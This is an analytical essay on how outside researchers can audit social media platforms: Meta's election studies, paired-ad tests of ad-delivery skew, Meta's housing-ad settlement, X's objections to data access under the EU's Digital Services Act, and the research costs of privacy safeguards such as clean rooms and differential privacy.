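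The two sets of results are compatible. If an algorithm has lasting effects, switching it off for three months will not undo them, and Meta's experiment would find little. PsyPost reports that the researchers on the X study suspected this from the start. X in 2023 was also a very different platform from Facebook in 2020. Still, a reader who knew only the Meta studies would have worried less about feed algorithms in general.

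### Independence by permission

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner called this "independence by permission". He thought the research was trustworthy and independent, but that its independence depended on Meta allowing it, and he argued that the project should not be a model for others.

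Most of his examples concern what the academics could not ask or did not know. Some wanted to design and test new features that might reduce polarization, but Meta allowed only changes such as removing reshared posts. The lead researchers on one paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have had network data. When an academic objected, the Meta researcher explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data.

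Wagner could not tell whether that was a misunderstanding or a sign of something worse. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. He found the researchers eager to help in discussions of methods, though.

Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first. They had told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects, and the early headlines did suggest that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions. The order also had an innocent explanation, since experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. The academics agreed, so the paper on Facebook's whole information ecosystem had to wait, although its lead author needed it for tenure.

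Who gets invited also matters. The team drew on scholars already connected with Social Science One, whom Wagner said one could call pre-vetted by Meta. Ties between researchers and platforms may be common well beyond this team. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money or collaborated with their staff, but only 20% disclosed such ties. Most authors had no ties, and the 10% with the most accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration.

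A tie does not make a paper wrong, and the definition of a tie here is broad, since a grant from Google would count even for a study of Twitter. The companies may also just seek out the best researchers. It is more worrying that papers with ties were overrepresented in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms themselves work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot prove that the companies caused this, but it is what you would expect if platforms were more willing to help with studies of their users than with studies of their products.

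### Partnerships since 2025

Platforms still prefer this kind of arrangement. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes meetings at which platform representatives were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state hypotheses for the platforms to test. Other platforms hinted at legal action. The group is not neutral, since it includes one of the critics of the 2020 study and wants strong enforcement of the law, but the suggestion fits what Meta had already done.

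Under that arrangement, researchers would have even less control than the academics in 2020, who at least chose the methods and wrote the papers. It would also be hard to study anything nobody had thought of, because researchers who submit hypotheses without holding the data can't notice something odd in it and follow it up, as Giglietto did with the missing users.

In 2025, Meta also worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Microsoft and PayPal to bring together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss how AI agents should work, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. This public consultation may be useful for designing products, but it gives researchers no data on what Meta's platforms do.

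Voluntary cooperation has produced excellent experiments when a company wanted them, and Meta deserves credit for giving up its veto over the results. But Meta chose the country, the period and the range of questions, and it could stop cooperating. It does not appear to have repeated the study for the 2024 election, and academics could not have made it do so.

The people closest to the project seem to have drawn the same lesson. In 2023, participants warned against future collaborations that depend on a company's permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*. In February 2026 Tucker, who had co-led the academics, joined Lancieri and colleagues in calling for laws that guarantee researchers access to platforms' internal data. They also want journals to require authors to publish the terms on which a company gave them data,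 partly because academics could bargain harder if companies knew the agreement would be public.

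## What delivery data shows that outside tests cannot

A law giving researchers access to platforms' internal data would matter less if they could answer the same questions with outside tests. Ad delivery is a good place to check this because researchers have tested it from outside for more than a decade, and Meta has also had to show some of its delivery records to a reviewer.

In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google was more likely to show ads hinting at an arrest record when people searched for names given mainly to Black babies. Two years later, another team found that Google showed fewer ads for high-paying jobs to accounts registered as female. In their 2021 paper on job ads, Imana and colleagues point out that neither study could establish whether Google's algorithm or something else, such as competition between advertisers, caused the difference.

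### Two ways an auction can skew an audience

The platform's predictions alone can skew an ad's audience. In the invented example of the mechanic ad, Meta predicted that 4% of men and 1% of women would click, so the ad beat its rival in auctions to reach men but lost to it in auctions to reach women.

Now suppose Meta predicts a 4% chance for women too, so that the ad is worth 0.05 in every auction. Other advertisers are more eager to reach women, so the rival ad is worth 0.03 in a man's auction and 0.06 in a woman's. The mechanic ad again reaches only men. Meta's model distinguishes between men and women in the first case but not in the second, yet the advertiser's report looks the same in both.

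Competition among advertisers does affect who sees real ads. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran identical Facebook ads targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The people reached were over 55% men for ads with very low budgets and under 45% men for ads with high budgets. The likely reason is that women cost more to reach, so ads with small budgets lose the auctions for them.

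### The paired-ad method

Ali and colleagues compared ads that ran side by side to separate the effect of the platform's predictions from other influences. The auditor buys two ads with the same target audience, budget, goal and running time, and changes only what they advertise. Both ads face the same competitors and the same mix of people online. If 60% of the people who see one ad are men, the reason may be that more men were online that day. But if the other ad's audience is only 50% men, the platform has probably treated the two ads differently.

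The gap could also be luck, so auditors calculate:

Z = (s1 − s2) / sqrt(s(1 − s)(1/n1 + 1/n2))

Here s1 and s2 are the shares of each ad's views that went to the group in question, n1 and n2 are the numbers of views, and s is the group's share of the combined views. The bottom of the fraction is roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce. Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant if Z is above 1.96. Chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

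Suppose women get 55% of one ad's views and 50% of the other's, so s is 52.5%. If each ad had 5,000 impressions, Z is 0.05 / 0.01, about 5.0, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. If each had 200 impressions, Z is 0.05 / 0.05, about 1.0, and the auditor would have to report no significant difference, even though the platform may be skewing the ads just as much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the auditor needs almost 1,600 impressions per ad. An auditor with a small budget can therefore miss a real skew, and a platform can't fairly treat such a result as showing that its ads aren't skewed.

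The formula also assumes that the views are independent. If the platform showed each ad five times to each of 1,000 people, the 5,000 impressions provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent views, and Z falls from 5.0 to about 2.2. Auditors can reduce this problem by counting people instead of impressions when the platform reports both numbers. But some people may see both ads, and Imana and colleagues note that only the platform knows who they are.

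### What paired ads have found

Ali and colleagues first tested ads for stereotypically male and female products, using the same targeting and budget for each. The audience for their bodybuilding ad was more than 75% men, and the audience for their cosmetics ad was more than 90% women. The picture caused most of the difference. When they swapped the pictures halfway through a run, the audiences reversed within an hour, while men's and women's click rates did not change significantly.

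This suggested that Facebook was judging the pictures itself instead of waiting to see who clicked. To check, the team made pictures that were 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the image. When the ads could go to anyone in the United States, the invisible "male" pictures reached about 60% men and the invisible "female" ones about 45%, much like the visible versions. Viewers' reactions to the pictures could not have caused that gap, so Facebook must have been classifying the pictures automatically.

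The team then advertised real jobs and homes. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% men and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% women for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black. The whole study cost over $8,500. Ali and colleagues cautioned that these results described how Facebook delivered their own ads, and that other lumber ads might reach a different audience.

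Facebook could have replied that it was finding qualified people, which American law allows, so the 2021 study compared jobs that needed similar qualifications. Besides the pizza and grocery driving jobs, Imana and colleagues advertised software jobs at Netflix, where 35% of technical staff were women, and at Nvidia, where the figure may have been as low as 14%. They also advertised sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealer. They ran each pair of ads three times, and on Facebook all nine runs produced a significant gender gap that matched who already did the work.

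Advertisers can ask Facebook to show an ad to people likely to respond or to as many people as possible. In the nine runs, the team asked for people likely to respond, so Facebook might have said it was only doing what the advertiser wanted. When the team asked for as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three runs for each kind of job still had a significant gap. The advertiser's goal made the skew worse, but it wasn't the only cause.

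The LinkedIn results are harder to interpret because the samples were small. Eight of the nine runs had no significant gap, and the ninth barely passed the threshold, in the opposite direction from the one expected. The paper gives full counts for one audience, in which men accounted for 51% of the identifiable views of the Domino's ad and 46% of those of the Instacart ad. That five-point gap is in the expected direction, but Z is only 1.6, and the same audience produced a six-point gap the other way for the two sales jobs, so it is more likely noise. LinkedIn could have reduced the doubt by looking up the viewers whose locations it had withheld.

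*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the method to colleges. American for-profit colleges have a reputation for leaving graduates with heavy debts and poor job prospects. Black students make up 25% of their enrolment, against 14% at public colleges. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones, all of which taught online and were fairly easy to get into, and tested each pair twice. The for-profit college's ad had a larger share of Black viewers in all six tests, and the gap was statistically significant in five. Between Strayer University and Colorado State, the gap was 7 percentage points in a test with neutral pictures and 11 points in a test with the kind of pictures the colleges themselves use. The researchers also tested DeVry University, one of three private universities chosen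 because they had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, against 44% for the matching public university's ad.

### What the auditors had to guess

Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so both teams inferred it from location. North Carolina publishes its voter list, which includes race. The auditors uploaded lists of Black voters from one set of cities and white voters from another, and asked Facebook to show the ad only to those people. Facebook reports where an ad's viewers are, so if the Black voters were from Raleigh and the white voters from Charlotte, the auditors could tell the two groups apart by city. They then swapped the cities and repeated the test, in case the cities themselves affected the results.

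The method is clever but imprecise. About 10% of the views in the 2019 study came from outside the chosen areas, so the team could not assign them a race. The education team also tried using whole states instead of cities, and the audience for one for-profit college's ad was about 52% Black in one version and 70% Black when the states were swapped. The team suspected that people in the two states used the platform differently, but wrote that "only Meta has the data to confirm". Researchers can still compare two ads in such cases, because both are distorted in the same way, but they can't treat either percentage as the true one.

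Other auditors infer race or gender from clues such as names, which makes a real skew look smaller. Suppose Black people make up 55% of one ad's viewers and 45% of the other's, and the auditor guesses race wrongly for one viewer in five. The auditor will count about 53% and 47%. With 400 viewers per ad, Z falls from 2.8 to 1.7, so the skew is no longer statistically significant. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), by the same three researchers, confirms that such errors make paired-ad audits miss skew, and offers a correction that requires an estimate of how often the guesses are wrong.

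Outside testers also cannot see competing bids. The three researchers say that rival advertisers cannot explain the gaps they found because both ads in a pair face the same rivals. That is mostly right, but rivals can create a gap when one ad is better than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the better ad is worth 0.06 in every auction and the weaker one 0.03, while rival ads are worth 0.02 in men's auctions and 0.04 in women's. The better ad reaches both sexes and the weaker one reaches only men, although Meta predicted no difference between men and women for either ad.

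This can't explain the big results. In the budget experiment, competition moved the share of men by a little over ten points, while the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads were over sixty points apart. It is also unlikely to explain the job ads, because the ads for Domino's, Nvidia and the car dealer would each have had to be the weaker ad in its pair. But an outsider can't rule it out for a gap of a few points in a single pair, whereas Meta could do so by looking up the winning bids.

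Paired ads can show that Meta expected different groups to respond differently, but not whether it was right, which is the biggest unknown. Black users may really have been more likely to click on ads for for-profit colleges, because those colleges had recruited in Black communities for years, or the model may have learned an old pattern that no longer held. The difference might not matter much under American law, because under the doctrine of disparate impact an unequal outcome can be enough to require the platform to justify itself. But it matters a great deal for fixing the problem. If the model predicts badly, the platform needs to improve its predictions, but if it predicts well, the platform has to override it for some ads and accept fewer clicks.

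### Meta's settlement

In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta over housing ads and settled the case. According to its page on the case, the department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. A paired-ad test could not have established that, since it shows only the system's outputs. No court ruled on the allegation. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed.

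The more important term was that Meta had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads. VRS compares how an ad's impressions are divided between demographic groups with how impressions of all advertisers' ads were divided, over the last 30 days, among the people the ad could reach. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women in the audience normally get 50% of impressions each, but this ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, each differs by 10 percentage points and the variance is 10%. That is the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the audience's usual split.

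When the race or gender mix of an ad's audience drifts, VRS raises or lowers the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. The part that adjusts the bids never receives an individual's race or gender. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that, if the system works, the result is the same as if Meta had used those traits directly. Like the auditors, Meta only estimates race, using surnames and postcodes, but it has far more data than they do.

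The two sides agreed on targets. For example, 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions must have a variance of 10% or less by gender, and 81% must meet the same limit by race. Guidehouse, which reviews Meta's compliance, checks this using totals that Meta sends every four months.

In a 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside by running the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once unlabelled. They used ads for things like golf and hair products because Meta can reject an unlabelled housing ad. Half of the 36 pairs measured race and half gender. The variance by race was over 10% in all 18 tests without VRS and under 10% in all 18 with it, so VRS does what the settlement requires. But the ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad,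 VRS narrowed the gap while fewer people in both groups saw the ad.

Guidehouse could not have found this because it gets data on impressions, but not on costs or the number of people reached. By the settlement's measure, an ad is perfectly balanced between men and women if 100 men each see it once and one woman sees it 100 times.

The auditors did not know the 30-day baseline, which Guidehouse had, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads with VRS. That is somewhat circular, because those ads were bound to look close to their own average. The result still seems sound, since the hair-product ad labelled as housing went to an audience that was 43% to 44% Black in all three repetitions, compared with 60% to 65% without VRS. But Meta could have removed the doubt by disclosing one number per ad.

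Neither outside auditors nor the public can tell which ads Meta exempts from the 10% limit. The target for race lets 19% of ads miss that limit, and it counts every ad equally, whatever its size. Using a sample of political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that if the exempt 19% were the biggest campaigns, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. The researchers don't claim that Meta exempts the biggest campaigns, but they recommend that Guidehouse check, which it could do because it receives impression counts for each ad.

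Meta also applied VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads. When the team relabelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, much closer to the result without VRS than to the housing result. The team tested a single ad on three audiences, so this is weak evidence about job ads in general. But Meta publishes no targets for those categories, so outsiders have no better evidence.

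In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that the court would oversee Meta's compliance with the settlement "through June 27, 2026", and a department letter to the judge on behalf of both sides said the agreement would end on the same date. Unless the court extended it, oversight is now over, and the agreement no longer requires Meta to send Guidehouse its figures. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest revised in December 2024. Meta may well have kept VRS running, and outsiders can still test it by buying ads. But without a reviewer, nobody outside Meta has a regular way to check how it treats real housing ads.

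The case is close to a direct comparison between outside tests and a platform's records, and neither did well alone. Guidehouse had totals for thousands of real ads but no way to check them. The auditors ran a proper experiment on a few dozen ads of their own and found the cost that the official figures left out. Whether delivery data is better than an outside test therefore depends on which fields the platform hands over.

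### The records that would answer the question

These are the fields an auditor would want for each ad, with what each would give away:

| Field | What it would settle | What it reveals about users | What it reveals about the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted people who were online, by group | Whether the right people were there to see the ad | Little, as totals | When and where people use the platform |
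| Impressions and people reached, by group | The size of the skew, including repeat views | Little, unless a group is very small | Little that the advertiser should not know |
| Predicted chance of a response | Whether the model expected less from one group | A guess about each person's interests | How well the ranking model works, its most valuable secret |
| Actual responses, by group | Whether the prediction was right | What people clicked, if not totalled | How well the ads perform |
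| The platform's bid and any VRS adjustment | Whether the bidding caused or reduced the skew | What the platform thinks a person is worth | Its bidding strategy |
| Quality score | Whether the platform marked the ad down | Little | How to game the score |
| Value of the winning ad, and the price | Whether competition caused the skew | Little, as averages | What other advertisers pay |
| Estimated race, and its error rate | Whether the group totals are reliable | A sensitive guess about each person | Weaknesses in the platform's method |

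Nobody can get the most revealing fields by buying ads. An auditor who had them could rerun the auctions with one number changed. Suppose the mechanic ad entered 1,000 auctions for men and 1,000 for women, and won 400 and 100. The auditor replaces only the predictions for women with those for men, and finds that the ad would have won 300 of the women's auctions. The predictions therefore account for 200 of the 300-win gap, and stiffer competition for the other 100. Paired ads cannot separate these two causes, however many the auditor buys. The split is only an estimate, since an ad that won more often would have spent its budget sooner and its rivals might have bid differently.

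Delivery data would let auditors study ads they did not buy. A paired test needs two ads designed to match, but a real employer usually runs only one. Checking whether actual housing or job ads reach people fairly therefore requires the records of those ads. A public ad repository helps an auditor find the ads but doesn't include predictions or losing bids.

Platforms could share most of these fields as group averages instead of individual records, because an auditor needs only the average prediction for women and for men. In the education paper, Imana and colleagues propose that platforms build a standard interface through which researchers could query the algorithms' outputs in a form that protects individuals. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an average prediction still reveals something about the model, and the value of a winning ad is partly another advertiser's information.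 An auditor could often manage with less, such as the ratio between the average predictions for two groups, which would show a difference without helping a rival much.

Auditors who have a platform's records still need outside tests, because the platform produces those records and can get them wrong. Facebook, for example, left about half of its American users out of the data it gave to academics. An auditor can check for such errors by buying 20 ads and comparing the results with the platform's log of the same ads, but not by looking at the log alone.

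### Feeds have the same problem

An auditor who buys an ad can at least choose its targeting and get a report on its audience, but one who only sees the ads an account receives can do neither. A 2024 audit by Kaplan and Sapiezynski, cited in *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), found that the age on a TikTok account affects the ads it gets. *From Scroll to Sale* examines whether the price of the user's phone does too. Unless the auditor knows what targeting the advertisers chose, a difference between accounts could come from that targeting or from TikTok's delivery.

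A feed ranks ordinary posts, like ads, by predicting how each person will respond, but auditors have no equivalent of an advertiser's report showing who saw a given post. They therefore have to infer how the system works from how it responds to controlled behaviour, as *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) explains. If a test account that watches fitness videos starts getting videos about extreme dieting, the auditor can't tell whether the system predicted that the user would like them or just had few other videos to offer.

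This has limited the field for years. *#TulsaFlop* (2020) noted that, apart from a 2015 study that Facebook ran on itself, audits of social media had been small and not very realistic, partly because APIs made it hard to study what users actually look at. The useful records for a feed would be similar to those for an ad: which posts the system considered for a person, the score it gave each one, which it showed, and whether the person stopped to watch. These records would reveal much less about other companies than auction records do, since they contain no rival bids, but more about users, because a list of everything a person lingered on is more intimate than a list of the ads they saw.

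## Whether outside access harms users or the platform

The records that would best explain how a feed works are also the ones users would least want strangers to read. In its reply to the European Commission's charges, X listed the harms that could follow if outsiders got data. Most of the list concerned posts and profiles that anyone can see on the site, where the privacy risk ought to be smallest. X's arguments and the answers to them are in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025).

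### What X said could go wrong

X argued that even public data can be sensitive. A researcher's copy of a post survives after the user deletes the original or a court orders the platform to take it down. A large collection of posts can also reveal things that no single post does, such as a pregnancy the user never mentioned. X said its cautious approach was "prudent and lawful" because the Commission had offered no guidance on how to reconcile access with the GDPR.

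X also worried about impostors who would pass the data to a competitor, or to a hostile government that wanted to sway an election. It cited Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from photos it had scraped from the web without permission. The case is good evidence that scraping can do people lasting harm, since they can't change their faces, but it is poor evidence about researchers, because Clearview is a company and was not doing research in the public interest.

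X's trade secrets argument was vaguer. X said third parties could gain a commercial advantage by analysing its public data in bulk, although trade secrets are not normally public. It cited European and World Trade Organization rules to support the claim.

X's other arguments were about scraping. It said that scrapers send "millions or even billions of requests", which slow the site down for real users, whereas its API can handle automated requests in large numbers. It also said that scrapers bring fake accounts and spam, which make users trust the site less and may drive them away. X argued that it would lose money, because developers who could scrape for free would stop paying for the API, and that a duty to tolerate scraping would interfere with its property and its freedom to run its business.

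### Two cases in which researchers wronged people

The best-known evidence for X's worries comes from Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built an app called thisisyourdigitallife that collected Facebook data about the people who installed it and about their friends, who did not know. Kogan's company gathered the data of up to 87 million people and shared some of it with SCL Group, the parent company of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Facebook £500,000, then the maximum, for failing to check the apps and developers on its platform. The ICO said in its announcement, reproduced in PogoWasRight's *ICO issues maximum £500,000 fine to Facebook*, that Facebook had learned of the misuse in December 2015 but did not suspend SCL until 2018.

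The data had spread by then. The ICO (2020) told a parliamentary committee that it had found copies in various places, "with little thought for effective security measures", and that some of the people involved held data in Gmail accounts. It had to ask everyone it contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies. Facebook also paid the ICO's fine and the far larger American settlement for what others had done.

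So a platform has good reason to fear what happens to data after it leaves. But the case is a weaker argument for letting platforms choose who gets the data, because Kogan used the ordinary channel for app developers, which Facebook ran and had failed to police. Facebook later said it had "significantly" restricted what such apps could collect (Wired-Gov, *Statement on an agreement reached between Facebook and the ICO*). That change closed the gap without shutting out researchers. Cambridge Analytica and its parent had also bought most of their data on the open market, more than 130 billion data points by one estimate. Bruns and Vodden (2026), in *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments*, think Meta and Twitter used the scandal as an excuse to cut back their APIs.

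The second case is more recent and did not involve an API. Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post 1,783 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, users gave the comments 137 of the marks the forum reserves for arguments that shifted someone's view. The accounts used invented identities, including a male rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A separate bot scanned people's profiles so that the comments could be tailored to them, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*.

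Nobody on the Reddit forum had agreed to take part in the experiment, which used AI-generated posts. The university had approved the study. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The moderators said the researchers had changed their design partway through without consulting the ethics commission again, according to *Did AI Bots Secretly Invade Reddit Forum, Manipulate* (2025), from the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, and it considered legal action. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).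 It also promised to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before future experiments (PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*).

The Zurich team was studying persuasion, not auditing Reddit, and it used only what any visitor could see, so Reddit could not have stopped it by refusing to share data. But the experiment does support X's point about public data, since ordinary profiles were enough to tailor an argument to a stranger. It also suggests drawing the line at fake accounts that argue with people, because these deceive users about things that matter to them, as well as deceiving the platform. Most audits need only accounts that scroll, which deceive the platform alone.

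### How the Commission answered

The Commission's best reply was that X was selling the data. Paying customers of X's API could get everything that approved researchers got, in the same detail, and a rival company or a hostile government could easily afford it. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, conclude that data on sale to anyone who pays cannot plausibly be too sensitive for vetted researchers. X even advised the researchers it turned down to look at its commercial plans, which is hard to reconcile with a concern that they might be spies.

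X's own rejections also weaken its defence. X cited privacy, security or confidentiality in only a small share of them, and its standard rejection emails had no wording for such concerns. The Commission blacked out the exact numbers in the published decision, so outsiders can't check how small the share was. In most rejections, X said that the application lacked detail or that the research was not solely about systemic risks in the EU. The rejections don't prove that every applicant was safe, because an applicant rejected for lack of detail might also have failed on privacy later.

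The Commission also pointed out that when Twitter still gave academics free access, it had described research as a defence against the kind of manipulation that X now said research might enable.

The Commission answered that X could exempt qualifying researchers from its scraping ban and keep blocking everyone else. There are far fewer qualifying researchers than scrapers, so they would add little load. Some audits also need very little data. Bekavac and Mayer's comparison of feeds and research APIs, for example, used about 4,000 posts. X would lose income from the exemption only if the researchers would otherwise have paid, and the Commission thought X's argument amounted to using the ban to promote its paid API. It also decided that X could not charge qualifying researchers, and that even if a fee were lawful, it could only cover the cost of access.

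The Commission's answer is less convincing on how X would tell researchers from spammers. A researcher's program looks much like a spammer's, so X may have to block both or neither unless researchers register with it first. But a platform that knows which visitors are auditors can show them a tidier version of the site, much as Meta cleaned up the results of searches that Japanese regulators were likely to run. Researchers could instead register with a regulator, which would confirm their status only after a block or a complaint. This would reduce the risk, but some studies would be interrupted.

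Amazon argued that the DSA's extra duties for the largest platforms, including the duty to give researchers data, violated its freedom to run a business. It lost in the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025). Amazon said that the law could force it to disclose unlimited amounts of data, some of it confidential. The judges answered that a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, and that researchers must show they can keep the data secure. Amazon also complained about the cost of changing its computer systems, but neither it nor the trade association supporting it gave an estimate. The judges also found that the duties did not take away Amazon's property, since it still owned its platform.

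Amazon's evidence on trade secrets was also weak. Amazon argued that rivals could copy an advertiser's strategy from the public ad repository, and its economic study based part of this argument on research from 1953. The judges doubted that those findings applied to online platforms. They noted that anyone can already see an ad's content, and that the repository does not publish sales.

The ruling means that the right to run a business is a poor reason for refusing everyone access. It doesn't establish that access places little burden on platforms or that every request is reasonable, because a law fails this court's test only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its purpose.

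### Which reasons survive

| X's reason | Data that anyone can see | Data that only the platform holds |
|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | Justifies rules on storing, linking and deleting data | Strong; justifies approval of each study and secure handling |
| Impostors | Justifies checking who applies, but not if the same data is on sale | Strong; someone has to vet applicants |
| Trade secrets | Weak | Strong for predictions and rivals' bids, though averages often suffice |
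| Server load | Justifies speed limits | Small, though preparing the data takes staff time |
| Fake accounts | Strong against accounts that talk to people, weak against those that watch | Does not arise |
| Lost income | Justifies keeping out companies that pose as researchers | Arises only if the platform sells the data |
| Right to run a business | Rules out unreasonable demands, not access | The same |

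So for public data, X's reasons support conditions on access, not a refusal. They are an even weaker case for removing information about the platform itself. Bekavac and Palmieri report that TikTok's research API returns 32 of the 186 fields TikTok sends to an ordinary browser. The missing fields, as on Instagram, are largely moderation labels, AI labels and signs that the platform has reduced a post's reach. These mostly record what the platform did to a post, so it is hard to see how the poster's privacy could explain leaving them out when the API includes the post itself.

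Privacy is a much better reason for caution with non-public data because users never published it. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) gives the example of a platform that predicts someone will be very interested in content about disability support. Anyone who sees that prediction can guess that the person is disabled or cares for someone who is, and a wrong guess could be worse for the person. Yet these predictions are what an auditor most needs to explain a skewed audience, so the choice of safeguard matters a great deal.

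### What each safeguard costs research

Vetting checks who the researchers are and what they plan to do. It would keep out Clearview, but it might not have kept out Kogan, who was a real academic, or the Zurich team, which had its university's approval. Vetting works better if somebody also checks afterwards where the data went. It also slows research and favours universities with staff who can fill in long forms. Journalists and small campaign groups, who did much of the auditing described so far, lose the most.

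Removing identifiers usually means replacing names with codes, which does little to protect people who post publicly, because anyone can paste the text into a search engine and find the author. Deleting the text as well would protect the author but leave a misinformation researcher with nothing to read. The DSA's preamble says platforms should remove or disguise identities unless that would make the research impossible. Bekavac and Palmieri list how to protect people in those cases as an unsolved problem.

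Platforms also withhold small numbers, but auditors may still be able to work out what one person did. Suppose a platform refuses to report on groups of fewer than 100 people. An auditor asks how many of 101 named people clicked on an ad for debt advice, and the answer is 31. The auditor then asks about the same group without Anna, and the answer is 30, so Anna must have clicked. In their 2021 study of job ads, Imana and colleagues warned that improvised measures often fail to give the promised privacy. Such a measure had also limited their own study, because LinkedIn withheld the locations of many viewers.

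**Clean rooms** address the problem that Kogan exposed by keeping the data inside and letting researchers take out only summaries. Bruns and Vodden, who have worked in Meta's version, report that researchers at first had to connect to a virtual Windows computer, then from there to a virtual Linux computer, and then start a programming notebook to query Meta's servers. This was extremely slow from outside the United States. A newer version runs in a web browser and is much easier to use, but on the first of every month it deletes all the data that researchers have retrieved. This respects people who have since deleted their posts, but it also makes it very hard to follow anything for longer than a month.

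Clean rooms also restrict some researchers more than others. The work requires writing code, which shuts out many people in media studies who have been among the platforms' sharpest critics. Researchers usually can't export even a small sample to read and label by hand, and they can't send posts to a commercial AI model to label. They also can't move data from one platform's clean room to another's, so a study of how a rumour moved from TikTok to Facebook can compare only final totals.

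Bruns and Vodden accept that the privacy concerns are real, but say that harm from academics sharing data has been "exceptionally rare". That may understate the harm, because they are researchers defending their own profession and some leaks never come to light. Still, a clean room seems excessive for posts by politicians and newspapers, which are useful to preserve even after they are deleted. A clean room makes much more sense for a list of what individuals watched.

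### Adding noise

**Statistical noise** protects people by making published totals slightly wrong on purpose. The usual standard is differential privacy. Take two data sets, D1 and D2, that are identical except that one of them includes one more person. A method M of producing results is differentially private if, for any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D1) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D2) in S]

The privacy parameter, ε, limits how much one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.5, no result is more than about 1.65 times as likely with Anna in the data as without her, so an auditor who sees the result learns little about Anna. A smaller ε protects her better but requires more noise.

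For totals, a platform can draw the noise at random from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise depends on how much one person could change the total:

scale = most that one person can add / ε

Suppose a platform reports how many times women saw an ad, counting at most 20 views per person. With the privacy parameter ε set to 0.5, the Laplace noise added to the count has a scale of 20 / 0.5 = 40. Its standard deviation is the scale times the square root of 2, or about 57 views. That is an error of about 1% if the true count is 5,000, which hardly matters, but 57% if the true count is 100, which makes the figure nearly useless.

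Noise therefore harms research on small groups and small ads most, including research on small minorities who may have the most reason to worry about discrimination. It can also weaken larger audits. In the earlier example of two ads with 5,000 impressions each, adding noise of this size to each count of women's impressions would cut Z from 5.0 to about 2.7. The gap would still be significant, but a gap half as large would not be.

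Counting people instead of views would reduce the noise, because each person could then add only 1 to the count. The scale of the noise would fall to 2 and its standard deviation to about 3. But a count of people leaves out repeat views, which an auditor of Meta's housing ads would also want to know about. An auditor who wants both figures has to accept more noise in each.

Each additional question also weakens privacy. An auditor who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would remove most of the noise and most of the protection. The platform therefore has to set a total privacy budget and divide it among the questions. If ten questions share an ε of 0.5, each gets 0.05, and the standard deviation for views rises to about 566, or 11% of a count of 5,000.

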